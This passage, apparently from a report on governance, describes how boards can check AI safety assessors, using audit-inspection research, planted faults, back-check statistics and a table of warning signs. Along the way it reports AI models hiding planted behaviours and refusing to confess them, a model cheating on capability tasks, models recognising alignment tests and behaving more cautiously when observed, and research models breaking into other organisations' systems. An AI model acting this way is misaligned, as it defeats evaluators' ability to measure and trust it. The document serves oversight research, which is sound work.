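An assessor may report few findings because the system is safe, and reporting many doesn't prove that the assessor is strict. Similarly, going-concern warnings did not indicate a good audit in Aobdia's data.

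The most informative measure is probably the share of findings that changed a decision, but someone has to judge which findings count. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small to reveal much about risk, but still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. The finding therefore improved the argument without changing what Anthropic did with the model, and the board should record it that way.

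METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised argument. It had done the same in March for two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). If a company instead corrects its report privately and publishes only the final version, readers can't tell how many problems the assessor found, if any.

A company can also publish what it did with each recommendation. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining them. It recorded which suggestions it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. A reader can calculate the adoption rate from such a record, but a company could raise that rate by accepting every trivial suggestion and rejecting any that would take a lot of work.

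Time to repair can look misleadingly short if a company counts from when it discovered the fault rather than when the fault began. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, an automated filter. If a company repairs such a gap the day after discovering it, the time to repair is one day counted from discovery but eleven months counted from the start of the fault. An average of completed repairs can also mislead because it leaves out faults that are still open. If a company fixes six faults in five days each and has left four others open for 200 days, its average is still five days, so it should also publish the age of every open fault.

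Refusals are informative only alongside the assessor's requests, since an assessor that asked for nothing would have no refusals to disclose. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, recorded that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks. It also recorded which versions of the model evaluators could use and whether any had the safety filters off. These details show what opportunity evaluators had to challenge OpenAI, but not whether they used it.

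The auditors in Gujarat gave themselves away by reporting most factories as slightly below the legal maximum. At least one AI result has also fallen just inside a limit. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI making overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below twice as fast. In November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that it already had.

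An estimate just below two could be honest, or a company could have chosen it to stay under the threshold. Honest estimates would pass through that range if AI was steadily speeding up research. Several results in a row just short of a limit would be more suspicious than one, especially if another team got higher results from the same data.

Assessors can greatly influence such results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance on simulated cyberattacks improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An assessor who wanted a reassuring score could stop at 10 million, so the budget and the scoring rules should be fixed before testing begins.

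### Planted faults

A more direct test is to hide faults in the material that an assessor will examine and count how many it reports. Someone who answers to the board should plant the faults in copies of models and records, never in live systems, and keep a sealed list of them. The assessor can be told that some faults are planted, but not which ones. It then can't protect its relationship with the company by reporting only the planted faults, so the exercise tests its willingness to report as well as its skill.

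*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 56 language models built for this kind of test. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or a habit of deferring to the user, and does not confess to it when asked. The researchers had an automated investigator examine the models with different tools. Its success depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from artificial documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made models harder to expose.

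A high score may only mean that the planted faults were easy, so a board should use faults of varying difficulty and give several assessors the same ones. The board also needs new faults each time, because Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and an assessor could practise on them. Some faults should be in the paperwork, such as a log showing that a monitor was off for a weekend, because an assessor that only tests models would miss them.

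Planted faults also help explain why an assessor found so few real ones. Suppose it reports 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%, along with nine real ones. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, there are about 15 real faults (9 ÷ 0.6), and six remain undiscovered. With only 20 planted faults, the true discovery rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, implying 11 to 25 real faults. If the assessor had instead found 18 planted faults and no real ones, the system would probably be fairly safe. If it had found only two planted faults and no real ones, we would learn almost nothing about the system.

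### Back-checks and repeated work

A board can also have a second assessor back-check what the first has approved, using its own methods. If a share *f* of the approvals are false and the board picks *n* of them at random, then

P(finding at least one false approval) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 30% of approvals are false, ten back-checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one false approval. If 5% are false, the chance is only 40%, and it takes 59 back-checks to reach 95%.

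This assumes that a back-check always detects a false approval. If it detects only half, *f* in the formula has to be halved, and the board needs about twice as many checks.

| False approvals | Ten checks that always detect them | Ten checks that detect half | Checks for 95%, if they always detect | Checks for 95%, if they detect half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 80% | 9 | 19 |
| 10% | 65% | 40% | 29 | 59 |
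| 5% | 40% | 22% | 59 | 119 |

Ten back-checks will usually expose an assessor that approves nearly everything, but they will often miss one that is only occasionally lenient. Even if all ten confirm the assessor's approvals, up to a quarter of its approvals could still be false.

The formula also assumes a large number of approvals to choose from. An assessor might approve only 20 safety claims in a year. If one of them is false, ten checks have a 50% chance of finding it, and 19 checks are needed for a 95% chance. The board can get a larger sample by checking individual tests instead of whole reports.

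Back-checks can also make an honest assessor look lenient. If the second assessor wrongly disputes one in 20 sound approvals, ten checks of an assessor whose approvals are all sound will produce at least one dispute 40% of the time. A third team should look at the evidence before anyone treats a dispute as proof of leniency.

Independent repetition is cheaper because the second team repeats only part of the first team's work, using the same data and methods. This can expose skipped tests, invented figures and mistakes, but not a method that was wrong from the start. It would suit an assessment like METR's (2026) pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. If 21 of the 212 scores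 were wrong, a team that reran 20 of the benchmarks at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one wrong score.

Assessors must not be able to predict which of their work will be checked. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that partners at large US audit firms could predict when their own firm would inspect them and which audit it would choose. Their teams put extra effort into that audit. A later version of the study, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that effort returned to its old level after a good rating but rose after a bad one. A board should therefore draw its sample only after the assessor has handed in all its work.

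Anthropic could try some of this wherever two of its assessors share a speciality. It is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

### What public inspection of auditors achieved

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected the work of US auditors since 2003. Its inspectors review parts of selected audits, usually the riskier ones. The effect of these inspections is hard to measure because the board inspects every US firm that audits listed companies, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

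*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, could inspect with those it could not. Foreign companies listed in the United States need auditors who are subject to PCAOB inspection, but some governments have barred its inspectors. Where inspectors had access, auditors issued more going-concern warnings and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and the clients showed less sign of manipulating their profits. Lamoreaux found no difference between the two groups of auditors before inspections began, which makes it less likely that countries open to inspection already had better auditors. The effect appeared whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

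Going-concern warnings are a poor measure of quality, so the result for control weaknesses deserves more weight. An early version of the study, *Blind Spots*, also describes access as similar to the threat of inspection. Actual inspections seem to improve audits further. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the board. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat.

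In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) compared US audit firms that inspectors had criticised to different degrees. They used 13,933 audit opinions on clients' financial controls from 2010 to 2013, and allowed for permanent differences between firms and for changes affecting all firms in a given year. When a firm's rate of deficient control audits rose from 2.7% to 38.5%, the predicted chance that it would later issue an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%.

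Three results suggest that firms didn't issue more adverse opinions just to please the inspectors. Clients with misstated accounts became more likely to receive an adverse opinion, as they should. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions didn't get milder inspections afterwards. Audit fees rose, at least at the large firms the board inspects every year, which suggests that auditors did more work. Criticism of other parts of a firm's audits had no significant effect on its control opinions, so auditors seem to have fixed what inspectors had criticised.

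Many problems remained. In 2013, the four largest firms gave adverse control opinions to only 9% of clients whose accounts later proved materially wrong, up from 3.8% in 2010. In the 2017 published version, DeFond and Lennox acknowledge that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improve US audits. They also report auditors' complaints that inspectors lack expertise and treat differences of judgement as failures.

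Inspections may also make the public trust audits more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested this by measuring how strongly share prices react when a company's profits differ from forecasts, since investors should react more to figures they believe. The board began inspecting different audit firms at different times, which helps to separate the effect of inspections from that of other reforms. In an earlier version of the paper, they compared 4,289 companies that had US auditors with 579 whose foreign auditors the board was not yet inspecting. Reactions grew stronger after inspections began, which they equate to a fall in the cost of capital from 10% to about 9.3%.

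The conversion relies on strong assumptions, and investors' trust is not the same as audit quality. Leuz advised the board and Gipper held a research fellowship there, although the board did not control their conclusions. Leuz told Clouse (*Public audit oversight may lower costs*, 2015) that the study leaves out the cost of inspections, so it can't show a net benefit.

Together, the studies are good evidence that inspecting auditors changes their behaviour. They are also encouraging for AI because the inspectors looked for missing evidence, without having to prove the auditor's conclusion wrong. An inspector could fault an AI assessor for approving a safeguard after only three attempts to break it, even if nobody knows whether the safeguard works.

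### Why AI assessors are harder to check

Two honest assessors can get very different results from the same model. In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, described in OpenAI's playbook, the model initially seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had cheated on some of them, and the estimate fell to about six hours. If a back-check gives 13 hours and the original report says six, the first assessor may have reviewed the results more carefully rather than been more lenient.

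Some models also recognise tests. When Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly, but Apollo found signs in 52% of samples that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce found models were slightly more cautious when they believed they were talking to staff of an AI company. Two assessors could therefore agree that a model is safe when it behaved well only because it recognised their tests.

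Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that assessors should sample a model's behaviour when it has no cues that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so a board should have assessors sample ordinary use and run deliberate tests.

The tests are also becoming too easy to show the limits of what models can do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on its 38 hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned in November that these abilities were getting harder to measure. A second team using the same tasks would also fail to find an upper limit, so its agreement would add little.

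Few people can repeat the most demanding work. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its gpt-oss experiments instead of rerunning them because few organisations outside the leading companies have the infrastructure. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which no current assessor is likely to have. Apollo Research points out that checking a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems, outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

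The field also has no agreed definition of a missed fault. US audit inspectors can compare an auditor's work with written standards, but Krywko notes that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. When METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold and Anthropic disagreed, there was no rule for deciding which of them was wrong.

A possible starting point is OpenAI's playbook, which recommends that assessors report the claim they tested, the exact system, the budget, and how they looked for cheating and test awareness. OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models, but most of this advice would make dangerous abilities harder to overlook. An inspector could fault an assessor for leaving out any of these items without deciding whether the model is safe.

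### Warning signs

Each sign below may have an innocent explanation, so it justifies investigating the assessor but not dismissing it. An assessor that misses most of the planted faults and also fails its back-checks should be dismissed.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Several reviews in a row have no serious findings | Plant faults before concluding that the system is safe |
| There are many findings, but none changed a decision | Have the board check how serious they were and ask managers for written reasons |
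| The assessor relied mainly on information from the company | Repeat a random sample of the company's tests and inspect the original records |
| The company edited the report, and only the final version is public | Give the board the assessor's first draft and publish a list of the changes |
| Repairs look fast, but old faults remain open | Publish the age of each open fault and have an outsider confirm repairs |
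| The company refused nothing, but the assessor asked for little | Ask another assessor what it would have requested |
| Results repeatedly fall just inside a limit | Order a back-check with the budget and scoring fixed in advance |
| Work is much better on the items the assessor expected someone to check | Choose the sample after the assessor has finished |
| A back-check contradicts an approval | Have a third team examine the evidence, and check more approvals if it confirms the error |
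| The model seems to recognise the tests | Treat good results as inconclusive and examine records of ordinary use |
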